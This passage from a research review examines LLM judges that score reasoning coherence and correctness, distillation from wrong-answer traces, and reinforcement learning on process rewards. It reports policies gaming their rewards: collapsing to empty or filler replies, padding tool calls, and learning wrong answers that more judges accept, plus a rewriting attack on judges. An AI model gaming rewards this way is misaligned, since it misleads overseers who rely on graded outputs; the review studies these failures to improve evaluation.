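Training only on invented mathematics left the student worse than before. Those traces also proceed step by step to a stated answer, so the appearance of reasoning isn't enough to improve the student. The large gap on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach an exact target, supports the same conclusion. A nearly right chain of operations is of little use in that puzzle.

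### Habits of working

Yu and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the student mainly learns to organise what it already knows. They tested their 4-billion-parameter student on the problems it had trained on. Its accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, although every trace it had seen for those problems ended in a wrong answer. The copy trained on right answers reached 36.4%. If the students had mostly been memorising answers, the copy trained on wrong answers should have got worse.

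In another test, the researchers trained larger students only on problems the students could already solve at least seven times out of eight. The students improved about as much as they did after training on 3,000 randomly selected problems, so new facts can't explain much of that gain.

Li, Cao and colleagues tried to separate the content of reasoning from its order by corrupting traces that had reached the right answer. The student averaged 62.0% after training on traces with 70% of their digits randomized, and 56.1% on traces with their steps shuffled. It had averaged 63.1% after training on traces with wrong answers but intact order. This is some evidence that a coherent sequence matters more in training a student than a right answer does. The content still matters, since accuracy fell to 2.7% when every digit was random.

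A student model trained only on the tidy, correct solutions, with the exploratory reasoning before them removed, scored 49.5%, well below one trained on complete traces with wrong answers. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the student needs to see how a solver handles errors and dead ends. Removing expressions such as "wait" lowered the score by only 3.3 points, so the wording seems to matter little.

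These habits can also persist through later reinforcement learning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) reports that models first trained on wrong solutions containing behaviours such as backtracking and verification did as well after reinforcement learning as models first trained on correct ones. But more exploration can sometimes hurt performance. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that removing frequently branching traces from a training set improved average performance on five benchmarks by 3.6%.

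### What a filter for right answers removes

Keeping only right answers also changes which problems the student model trains on, because teachers fail more often on hard ones. On GSM8K, Chandra and colleagues' teacher model gave usable wrong answers to only 594 problems, so they compared those with 594 right answers drawn at random from a much larger pool. Gemma-2-2B scored 40% after training on the wrong answers and 38% after training on the right ones. The wrong answers probably came from harder problems, which may be why training on them worked slightly better.

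In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) report a more striking result with the same weakness. To shorten a model's reasoning, they cut each trace down to the opening that a simpler model needed to solve the problem, and kept the whole trace if no opening was enough. Training on all 1,000 traces gave a score of 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 43.3% for training on only the 421 traces with right answers. On HMMT25, another competition, the scores were 53.3% and 33.3%.

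The larger set had more than twice as many traces, and the filter had removed many long ones on difficult problems. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the AIME difference is just two problems. In the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, the full method scored 59.4% on AIME but only 32.7% on HMMT25 with what appears to be the same model, so the 20-point lead on HMMT25 could be mostly luck. The model had scored 73.3% on AIME before this training, so training on either set lowered its AIME score.

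Yuan and colleagues found that adding wrong-answer traces to the training data lowered their students' average scores. The students averaged 50.76%, 53.18% and 59.83% after training only on right-answer traces, but 45.57%, 50.02% and 58.73% after training on all the traces. Wrong-answer traces may be more useful when there are few right-answer ones. One of Yu and colleagues' students averaged 20.4% after training on only 512 right-answer traces, and adding five times as many wrong-answer traces raised this to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of right-answer traces grew.

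### From imitation to reward

The experiments support one premise of the additive rule (R = 0.6c + 0.4q), that wrong solutions can contain something worth learning. They don't show that rewarding those solutions is safe, because imitation and reinforcement treat errors differently.

In the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers fixed the set of failed traces before training began and chose them only because their answers were wrong. One trace might contain a misread question and another a subtraction error, but both also contain sound methods. The student can learn what the traces share without learning any particular error well. A judge's mistakes are less varied, because if it misses a certain kind of error or gives high scores to a certain kind of false assurance, it will do so every time.

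Suppose 5% of failed traces include the sentence "I have checked this result" when no check took place. A student that imitates them will learn to write the sentence about 5% of the time. Now suppose a policy produces four wrong rollouts and only one contains the sentence. The judge gives that rollout a process score of 0.80 and the others 0.75. Under the additive rule the rewards are 0.32 and 0.30, and GRPO turns them into advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. Training then makes the sentence more common in the next batch, where the judge can reward it again. A developer who used a judge to choose which failed traces to imitate would reintroduce some of this selection, even without reinforcement learning.

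The source of the traces also matters, because a policy in reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts, while most of these students learned from another model's. Chandra and colleagues trained some students on solutions the students had written themselves. Gemma-2-2B reached at most 15% on MATH after learning from its own failures and 19% after learning from its own successes, compared with 17% for the untrained model with four worked examples. Llama-3.1-8B reached 20% after learning from its failures and 23% after learning from its successes, compared with 19% for the untrained model. These results are probably the closest to what a policy could learn from its failed rollouts, and they are much weaker than the headline figures.

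Chandra and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. A useful next experiment would train three copies of the same policy, varying how each learns from problems on which every rollout in a group fails. The first copy would get no update from these groups. The second would get positive advantages for failed rollouts picked at random, and the third for those a judge rated most coherent, with updates of the same size. The second copy would show the effect of training on failed rollouts in general, and the difference between it and the third would show what the judge's selection adds. The training would have to run for many rounds, because a preference that does little harm in the first round could build up later.

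Besides measuring accuracy on new problems, the researchers would need to give the remaining wrong answers to people, or to judges that had no part in the training, and record how often they accepted them. None of the fine-tuning studies did this or otherwise measured how confident or convincing their students' errors were. Yuan and colleagues warn that training on imperfect reasoning may lead to "convincing but flawed outputs", but they didn't test for it.

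The closest measurement comes from Tian and colleagues, who report that training on wrong answers raised the student's entropy by 35.67%, meaning that it spread its probability over more possible next tokens. A model can do this and still write assured paragraphs, so the increase doesn't show that the student's writing sounded less certain.

Measuring only accuracy could also miss a decline in the reasoning. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which student models learned from incorrect traces paired with correct answers. Their final answers were at least as accurate as those of students trained on correct traces, but their intermediate steps were worse.

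## Whether judges can score coherence apart from correctness

A coherence score adds something to an answer check only if the judge can assess coherence separately from correctness. If the coherence score follows the judge's opinion of the answer, adding the two scores rewards correctness twice. If good presentation also improves the judge's opinion of the answer, neither score measures what it is meant to. This matters most on tasks with no answer key, such as many proofs, where the judge has to supply both scores.

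Two steps from the library problem can test whether a judge separates coherence from correctness. Response C's "10 + 4 = 14" is false but follows from the step before. Response B's "40 − 8 = 30 books stay" gives the true number of books but doesn't follow. A judge scoring coherence should pass C's step and fail B's. A judge that mixes the two criteria may do the opposite.

### Hiding the later steps

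A judge that reads all of Response B knows that it ends at 17, and may forgive the bad subtraction for that reason. Do and colleagues designed causal stepwise evaluation, or CaSE, to prevent this kind of hindsight. For each step, the judge sees only the question, the earlier steps and the step itself, and applies one criterion at a time:

score of step k = Judge(criterion, step k | question, steps 1 to k − 1)

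To test it, they paired their 100 labelled grade-school solutions with 100 solutions to harder competition problems. Three mathematics educators labelled the competition solutions in the same way. About half the solutions in each set contain an invalid step. They could relate these labels to answer correctness only in the grade-school set, because every competition solution reaches the right answer.

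Seven language models then judged the steps, both with CaSE and with the whole solution in view. The table gives their average agreement with the human labels.

| Criterion and problems | Whole solution visible | Only earlier steps visible |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, grade-school | 70.9% | 90.7% |
| Correctness, competition | 73.5% | 90.7% |
| Relevance, grade-school | 87.3% | 88.0% |
| Relevance, competition | 83.0% | 84.9% |
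| Coherence, grade-school | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| Coherence, competition | 81.7% | 84.1% |

Hiding the later steps greatly improved judgments of correctness but made little difference to judgments of coherence. For GPT-4o, one of the judges tested, agreement on coherence fell from 91.2% to 90.3% on the grade-school set and from 83.8% to 83.6% on the other set. This may be because coherence depends on the earlier steps, which the judge receives either way.

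The coherence figures also overstate how well the judges do, because most steps are coherent and a judge could score well by approving everything. That strategy would score lower on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives coherent and incoherent steps equal weight. On this measure, GPT-4o using CaSE on the competition problems scored 0.82 for correctness but only 0.70 for coherence. These averages pool every kind of step, so they don't show how the judges treat steps where coherence and correctness differ, such as C's false but coherent addition.

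Even an imperfect coherence score can be useful for choosing training data. Do and colleagues used CaSE to select 1,000 solutions in which every step passed its checks for relevance and coherence. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on them answered 36.7% of test problems correctly, compared with 30.0% after training on 1,000 solutions that other researchers had selected for difficulty, diversity and quality. The share of its solutions that were coherent throughout also rose, from 46.7% to 53.3%. The gain in coherence is weaker evidence, because CaSE both selected the training data and graded the results.

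### One impression, several scores

Teachers who like an essay's argument may also mark its grammar generously. Psychologists call this the halo effect, where one overall impression influences every score. It is hard to measure because good essays tend to be good in several ways, just as sound reasoning tends to reach right answers. A high correlation between two scores therefore does not prove a halo effect. The evidence for one is the correlation that remains after accounting for real quality.

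Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured it in 12 language-model judges that marked 977 Brazilian practice essays on five criteria. A statistical model predicted each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion. Halo is then

H = average of corr(eⱼ, eₖ) over all pairs of criteria

where eⱼ is the judge's score on criterion j minus the predicted score. If H is 0, a judge that is unexpectedly generous on one criterion is no more likely to be generous on another. The 12 judges averaged 0.26, with a range from 0.15 to 0.49.

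It is less clear that the judges' halo is worse than that of human raters. Before collecting any data, Sunkavalli registered the hypothesis that the judges' halo would exceed that of trained human raters by more than 0.10. The difference was only 0.016 above that threshold, and the human scores came from different essays, in English, with different criteria. When Sunkavalli had the judges mark the same English essays as the humans, the judges showed less halo. Their median was 0.19 on one set of essays, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the other, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. But the human figures had been between 0.00 and 0.26 in the first analysis, so the measure depends heavily on how the statistical model is fitted. Sunkavalli treats the comparison with humans as unresolved, which seems right.

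The audit also found that average severity differed between judges by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. This would matter less in training because GRPO subtracts the group's average, so under the additive rule, being equally harsh on every rollout has no effect. A halo doesn't cancel out, because it can change which rollout scores higher.

Asking a language model for both scores in sequence can make them even harder to separate, because each score becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) asked GPT-4 to score news summaries for coherence (how well the sentences fit together) and then for consistency with the source article, a pair fairly close to coherence and correctness. GPT-4's two scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts.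 The experts gave nearly every summary a high mark for consistency, which would lower their correlation, but GPT-4's second score still added almost no information to its first.

They also moved coherence to different places in the list of four criteria and compared GPT-3.5's scores with the experts'. The rank correlation was 0.400 when the model scored coherence first and 0.368 when it scored coherence last. The drop is small, and both models are now very old, but the mechanism applies to any judge that writes several scores in one reply.

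A judge's verdict on one criterion can also depend on unrelated criteria scored alongside it. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a test in which judges applied each criterion alone and then the whole rubric in a single pass. On medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria, but all its verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. That is about what 88.7% agreement per criterion would produce with up to ten criteria, since 0.887¹⁰ is 0.30. Random variation explains little of the disagreement between the two methods, because the judges agreed with themselves at least 98% of the time when they repeated the same task. On research questions scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's verdicts matched on only 72.0% of criteria.

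*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) tested whether a writer could exploit judges' tendency to give similar scores on different criteria, which it calls "criteria entanglement". A language model rewrote stories to exploit this tendency without changing their basic meaning. Depending on the judge, between 19% and 38% of the rewritten stories gained at least half a point, compared with 4% to 19% in a baseline without the attack. The two judges that reason at length before scoring, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were the most vulnerable. The effect was weaker on role-playing dialogues, where the rubric deducts points for specific faults under each criterion.

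### Asking for one score at a time

One way to reduce the halo is to ask for each score in a separate call, so the judge never sees the other criteria or its earlier scores. When Sunkavalli tried this with six of the cheaper judges, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. Some halo remained, perhaps because the judge still read the whole essay each time and could form the same general impression.

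Separate calls can also introduce errors. Li and colleagues planted up to 20 faults in role-playing dialogues, each matching a detailed criterion. Judges that scored every dimension at once found at most about 15, however many there were. Scoring one dimension at a time removed that ceiling, but the judges then reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none. A judge given only one dimension seems prone to reporting faults that aren't there, which in coherence scoring would lower the scores of some sound solutions.

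Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on about 5,000 human-labeled response-criterion pairs. They mainly wanted to compare LLM judges with decision models, cheaper systems that choose among permitted verdicts without writing an explanation. Their main conclusions were the same whether the LLMs judged one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once. They didn't set out to measure halo, so this doesn't contradict Sunkavalli, but it suggests that judging each criterion in a separate call won't make a mediocre judge good.

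The judges also shared their mistakes. On all seven sets of responses with graded scales, they agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For essays by language learners, agreement was 0.38 among the judges and 0.18 between the judges and the labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Jev, one of the decision models, was confidently wrong, the language models repeated its error in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if their mistakes were independent. A developer who uses one model to score coherence and another to score correctness may therefore get many of the same errors in both scores.

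### How reasoning changes the verdict on an answer

Even with separate calls, a judge asked only whether an answer is right may still respond to how well the reasoning reads. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges without an answer key assess answers twice, once alone and once with the reasoning that led to them. The table gives the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted on 500 factual questions.

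| Judge | Answers by Qwen3-8B: answer only | Answers by Qwen3-8B: with reasoning | Answers by DeepSeek-V3.1: answer only | Answers by DeepSeek-V3.1: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

When a small model wrote the answers, the reasoning misled the weak judge but helped two of the three stronger ones. Qwen3-8B, for example, was asked to name the girl in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns". It assigned the song to the wrong album, then built a consistent story around the wrong woman. This is Response C's pattern, and weak judges accepted it. Stronger judges can use such reasoning to find the mistake, but it can also make them too suspicious of right answers. After reading the reasoning, Claude accepted far fewer wrong answers, but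 the share of right answers it rejected rose from 9% to 44%.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the writer, every judge accepted far more wrong answers. Even Claude accepted 63% of them, up from 12%. A strong judge is therefore not enough when the writer is also strong, as it usually will be when a developer is training a frontier model. The test was harsh in that the judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first. A judge that worked through the question before answering might accept fewer wrong answers.

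The pattern in mathematics is similar but less extreme for the best judge. Tu and colleagues took 70 right answers and 70 wrong ones from Qwen3-8B's solutions to competition problems. As a judge, Qwen3-8B accepted 37 of the wrong answers when it saw only the answer and 59 when it saw the reasoning. GPT-4o accepted 1 without the reasoning and 6 with it.

The most direct evidence that coherence affects judgments of correctness comes from an experiment that changed the reasoning but not the answers. The researchers made the reasoning for factual questions less coherent by inserting four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the length of the Earth's orbit. When the sentences came at the start, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%, although 44.8% of the answers were right. When they came at the end, GPT-4o still accepted 39.2%.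 Judges can evidently reject correct answers because of irrelevant sentences in the reasoning, and they can also accept wrong answers because the reasoning is coherent.

### Premises the judge supplies

A judge can also overrate coherence by filling in steps the writer left out. Suppose a fifth response to the library problem says "A quarter of 40 is 10" and then "30 + 4 = 34". The response doesn't explain the 30, but a reader who knows the problem will supply the missing subtraction without noticing.

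*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a formal logic solution that concluded something was controlled because it was operational and had dispensers, but never cited the rule connecting those facts to that conclusion. The language-model judges accepted the step, but a theorem prover, which can use only the premises it receives, rejected it. In another example, a judge made the opposite mistake, rejecting a valid step because it combined several inferences into one.

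These single cases don't show how often either mistake happens, but Wu and colleagues did measure overall accuracy. Their language-model judges agreed with human annotators on 77% to 87% of steps, even with a reference solution to consult. When a language model only translated each step into formal logic and the theorem prover checked it, agreement rose to between 98% and 99%. The annotators co-wrote the paper and the problems were synthetic, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a program should check inferences instead of a judge wherever it can.

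### Finding the step that does not follow

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested judges on free-form mathematics, which is harder to translate into a formal language. They took 450 solutions from PRM800K in which human labellers had approved every step. In each one, a language model replaced a step near the middle with a plausible version that did not follow, for example by reversing a comparison or misapplying a rule. In one test, the judge saw the altered step and the steps before it. In the other, it saw the whole solution and had to find the fault. The researchers also ran both tests on the original solutions to count false alarms.

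| Judge | Altered steps caught | Sound steps flagged | Altered solutions caught | Sound solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

All three judges caught most of the altered steps, but their false alarms make this less impressive. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps but also flagged nearly three times as many sound ones as o4-mini. When shown whole solutions, the judges flagged 40% to 55% of the sound ones. They were also better at noticing a problem than at locating it, and named the exact step in only 55.8% to 68.0% of altered solutions.

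The errors from judging one step at a time add up over a long solution, even though this method looks more accurate. The solutions had a median of 13 steps. If o4-mini flagged each sound step 10.4% of the time, independently of the others, it would flag at least one step in 76% of sound 13-step solutions. A reward that requires every step to pass would therefore penalize most good reasoning. A reward based on the share of steps that pass, like the q in the library example, would lose only about a tenth of its value.

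C2-Faith also does not fully separate coherence from correctness. Each altered step came after a series of correct ones, so a step that did not follow would usually be false as well. A judge could catch it by checking only whether it was true. A sharper test would include steps that are true or coherent but not both, like C's "10 + 4 = 14" and B's "40 − 8 = 30".

In their last test, Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution and asked the judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. Even with 70% deleted, the average rating stayed around 3. Some deleted steps may have been dispensable, but the ratings were also higher than those GPT-4.1 gave when it could see which steps were missing. This is consistent with judges supplying missing premises, and it means a policy may lose little of its coherence score by skipping the hardest part of an argument.

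### What a rubric author can do, and what it costs

The easiest measure is to leave correctness out of the rubric wherever a program can check the answer, so that the judge's opinion of the answer can't affect c. To stop the answer from affecting q, the author can withhold the answer key from the coherence judge and ask about each step before the judge sees the result. Where no program can check the answer, the author could ask for two verdicts on correctness, one with the reasoning and one without, and treat a disagreement as a warning. This doubles the number of calls, and Tu and colleagues' results provide no general rule for which verdict to trust.

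The wording of the criterion is easy to improve. A judge asked "Is the reasoning coherent?" can answer from a general impression, but one asked "Assuming the earlier steps are true, does this step follow from them?" knows how to treat C's 14. Xie and colleagues used a similar instruction when they counted sound steps in wrong solutions. The author could also require the judge to list the premises each step uses, which might expose a missing one. Listing premises would make the judge's reply longer, and its effect on halo is untested.

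Separate calls take more compute. The next table shows how many calls are needed to score one response on two criteria, and how much text the judge has to read. The text is measured in steps of equal length and excludes the question and instructions.

| Method | Calls for 4 steps | Text read | Calls for 20 steps | Text read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both criteria in one call | 1 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| One call per criterion | 2 | 8 | 2 | 40 |
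| One call per step and criterion, as in CaSE | 8 | 20 | 40 | 420 |

The cost of stepwise judging grows roughly with the square of the solution's length, because each call repeats all the earlier steps. Storing the processed text between calls can avoid much of this cost. One call per criterion is usually affordable. Rao and Callison-Burch's figures imply that the language models cost between about $2 and $20 for roughly 5,000 judgments. At the same prices, a training run of 200 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem, would need about 410,000 judgments for two criteria and cost roughly $150 to $1,700. Long solutions would cost more, and judging each of 13 steps separately would multiply the number of calls by 13.

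A developer who controls the judge's weights can instead train it to score several criteria in one pass without interference. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* proposes using the judge's own one-at-a-time analysis as the training target for its joint analysis, which requires no human labels. Agreement between Qwen3-32B's joint and one-at-a-time verdicts rose from 72.0% to 88.0% on the research questions but fell from 88.7% to 88.1% on the medical conversations. The training is done once, and each later evaluation needs only a single call. However, the method can only make the judge consistent with itself, so if the judge scores coherence wrongly when scoring it alone, the training will preserve that error.

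To find out whether a judge's two scores differ where they should, experts would need to mark a small set of steps like B's and C's separately for truth and coherence. The author would also need to repeat the check whenever the judge changes. Sunkavalli found that a new version of one model marked the same essays 133 points lower out of 1,000. Scoring 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the audit, and the smallest change took about 100 essays. The check covers only the kinds of reasoning in the sample, and a policy in training may start to produce other kinds.

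## Whether training on process scores produces convincing errors

When a judge scores reasoning incorrectly, training on those scores can reinforce bad reasoning in the policy. The risk is greatest when every rollout in a group is wrong, because the rollouts' rewards then differ only in their process scores.

### When every answer is wrong

Suppose a policy produces four wrong rollouts for a hard problem, and the judge gives them process scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Under the additive rule, R = 0.6c + 0.4q, their rewards are 0.36, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.04. The average is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.113, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If w is the weight on q, then for any group with no right answer

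Âᵢ = (wqᵢ − wq̄) / (wσ_q) = (qᵢ − q̄) / σ_q

where q̄ is the average process score in the group and σ_q is the standard deviation of those scores. The weight cancels, so even a coherence score meant only as a tiebreaker decides the whole update on problems the policy can't solve.

The next table shows the advantages in this group and how they change if the second rollout reaches the right answer with the same process score. The weight on c is 1 − w.

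| Rollout | q | All wrong, w = 0.4 | All wrong, w = 0.01 | Rollout 2 right, w = 0.4 | Rollout 2 right, w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +1.41 | +1.41 | +0.04 | −0.57 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +1.59 | +1.73 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.53 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −1.41 | −1.41 | −1.09 | −0.59 |

When the group contains one right answer, reducing the weight shrinks the gap between rollouts 1 and 4 from 1.13 to 0.02, as the developer expects. The gap stays at 2.83 at any weight if none of the answers are right.

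Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the same cancellation for a related method. They reward agreement with the majority answer and add or subtract at most 0.05 according to how confident the model was as it wrote. When all the rollouts agree, the weight on this adjustment approximately cancels, so GRPO amplifies it. In their experiments, the adjustment raised average accuracy by about two percentage points, so a process score that GRPO amplifies can still be useful if it favours the right things.

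Changing the algorithm can restore the effect of the weight. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would give rollouts 1 and 4 advantages of +0.16 and −0.16 at a weight of 0.4, and only ±0.004 at a weight of 0.01. With DAPO, process scores create a spread in reward, so the filter that Bay and Yearick describe would keep all-wrong groups unless the developer applied it to correctness alone. A gate on the process score would also exclude those groups.

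What the policy learns from such a group depends on why rollout 1 scored 0.9. It may have reasoned consistently after one slip, as Response C does, or the judge may have missed an error or rewarded the tone. Accuracy can't distinguish these cases, because all four answers are wrong. The clearest sign that training had made the policy's errors more convincing would be that graders not used in the reward accept more of its wrong answers than they did before training. If only the training judge's score rises, the policy may just have learned to produce padding or an empty response that this judge overrates.

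### A process reward model as the only reward

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, with a PRM's score as the only reward. The policy could solve almost none of the 30 problems. Few developers would train this way when they have an answer key, but the experiment closely resembles what happens under the additive rule when every rollout fails.

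The first process reward model (PRM), from Skywork, estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from the current step. The reward was the model's score for the last step. During training, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one problem solved.

To find out what the PRM was rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the policy's average reward on these problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording cut it to 0.472. That drop of 0.169 means 43% of the gain came from style. Rewording alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because it lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only 0.02 on average in a test of a larger Skywork PRM.

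The other 57% is not evidence of better reasoning either. Tiwari and colleagues call it the content component, but accuracy on the training problems barely changed, so the PRM must have rewarded content that led to wrong answers. Their tests on finished solutions suggest one way this could happen. When they inserted an unfounded assumption into a solution, the larger Skywork PRM lowered its score by only 0.15 on average, compared with 0.78 for a PRM from Qwen. Training a policy on scores like Skywork's therefore does little to discourage false premises.

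This is persuasive wrongness in a narrow sense. The policy's wrong solutions got higher scores from the PRM that trained it, but the researchers didn't test whether these elaborate solutions would also have scored well with other graders or convinced people, so we can't tell.

With the Qwen PRM, the policy failed in a different way. This PRM is designed to find the first error, and the reward was the lowest score of any step. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", and stop. That sentence contains no errors because it contains no mathematics. No reader would mistake it for a solution, so the policy had collapsed rather than learned to write convincing errors.

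### Adding up the step scores

*Stop Summation*, the paper that introduced PURE, reports similar collapses in policies with up to 7 billion parameters. It attributes them to the usual practice of adding the scores of all later steps to each step's own score.

The paper gives an example rollout from a real training run. The first three steps only plan the solution, and the other six carry it out, with several errors. The PRM scored the planning steps highly. Under summation, they received credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while all six solving steps received negative credit, as low as −1.24. Training on rollouts like this makes planning more likely and solving less likely, and the policy eventually learned to plan without solving anything.

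PURE uses the lowest of these scores instead of the sum, and gives no positive or negative credit to steps after the worst one. In practice it uses a smooth version of this rule. In the nine-step example, every step then receives negative credit, and the first wrong step receives the largest penalty, −0.32. PURE therefore doesn't reward the planning steps for their own high scores if the work that follows is bad.

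With summation, training of a 7-billion-parameter math model collapsed at step 25, even when some of the problems also had an answer check. By step 80, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum rule, training was stable for more than 200 steps.

But every run that used only the PRM eventually failed. In one, accuracy dropped sharply at step 270 as the process score rose. The policy had begun to answer problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing. The PRM scores each step without information about whether another will follow, so it gave these harmless remarks high scores. PURE's 49.3% with the PRM alone comes from the best saved checkpoint, so it predates this failure.

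The remedy was to check answers on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems and score the rest with the PRM alone. An empty response fails every answer check. Nothing in a problem indicates whether its answer will be checked, so a habit of writing empty responses loses reward overall. A habit of writing persuasive but wrong solutions should also lose reward, but only if the answer check gives different results for different rollouts of the same problem. The untrained model already solved 71.8% of problems on MATH-500, a test of similar problems, so most groups of rollouts probably contained at least one right answer. On problems that the policy almost never solves, checking 10% of the answers would help very little.

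Answer checks also missed a different kind of failure. When the researchers doubled the process rewards for another model, it began writing very long, repetitive responses that still ended in an answer the checker accepted. Training collapsed within five updates after these responses first appeared.

### More work and fewer finished results

Process scores can also reward activity that never leads to a result. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers with software tools. Each attempt takes many turns, and the model receives an outcome score only for the edit it submits at the end. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every turn. The advantage for a turn was

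advantage = outcome advantage + λ × process advantage

where λ is the process weight. Each part has its own average and standard deviation, so λ doesn't cancel when the outcomes are all equal.

The researchers compared a fixed λ of 0.5 with one that stayed at 0.5 for 20 updates and then fell to zero by update 30. The figures are averages over 81 test tasks, each attempted four times.

| Training | Overall score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts that ran out of budget |
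|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Process weight fixed at 0.5 | 0.334 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Process weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome score fell. The judge had rewarded the model for inspecting the footage and reflecting on its choices, which are sensible steps for an editor. The model kept repeating them until it ran out of budget, often without submitting anything. These extra actions were a form of padding, but they didn't make the errors convincing, because an unfinished edit doesn't persuade anyone.

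Reducing the weight kept some of the early benefit and avoided most of the later harm. The lead over outcome-only training came almost entirely from Fine Cut, the longest of the four types of task, where the reduced-weight run scored 0.293 and outcome-only training scored 0.201. On the other three types, the averages were 0.568 and 0.559. Fine Cut is also one of the harder types to grade. Its outcome score comes entirely from another Gemini model, so part of the gain could reflect biases shared by the two judges. The researchers also chose the period from update 20 to update 30 after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, and other tasks would need a different period.

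A developer using the additive rule couldn't copy this schedule directly. In an all-wrong group, lowering the weight on q from 0.4 to 0.2 and then to 0.01 would leave the GRPO advantages unchanged, so the process score would keep its full influence until the weight reached zero. Normalising the two scores separately, as Zhao and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

### Wrong answers that more judges accept

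The strongest evidence of convincing errors comes from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), which describes training against language-model judges that have no answer key. The reward came from three judges, and a response passed only if all three accepted it. This might seem safer than using a single judge, since a trick would have to work on all three.

Before training, the three judges accepted 41.2% of the policy's wrong answers. After training, they accepted 73.3%, averaged over three runs, while the policy's true accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, a fourth judge that was not used in the reward, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%. So the policy's errors had become harder for an independent judge to detect. Unlike the collapses, this change wouldn't show up as a drop in accuracy or as obviously strange responses.

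The experiment still differs from the additive rule in two ways. The reward included no measure of correctness to offset the judges' scores. The judges also assessed whether the whole response was acceptable, while a coherence judge would assess whether each step follows from the last. That narrower question may be harder to exploit, though the evidence on halo effects suggests that judges don't always keep to it.

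When a judge had to commit to its own answer before ruling on the response, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers in a check on 128 problems. Evidently, it could solve these problems but had previously given too much weight to the response's answer. This method relies on the judge's own answer, so it should work less well on problems that are too hard for the judge.

Other work suggests that better judges don't remove the risk. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to write misleading outputs, which also scored well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark graded by a language model.

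The average reward can rise while correctness falls, even when the judge accepts every right answer. If the judge also accepts some wrong answers, the average reward is the share of answers that are right plus the share that are wrong but accepted. Suppose right answers fall from 50% to 45% of the total while accepted errors rise from 5% to 15%. The average reward then rises from 0.55 to 0.60. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets out mathematical conditions under which this happens. It also reports the same pattern in a language model, along with a correction that reversed it.

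### Rubrics that reward coverage

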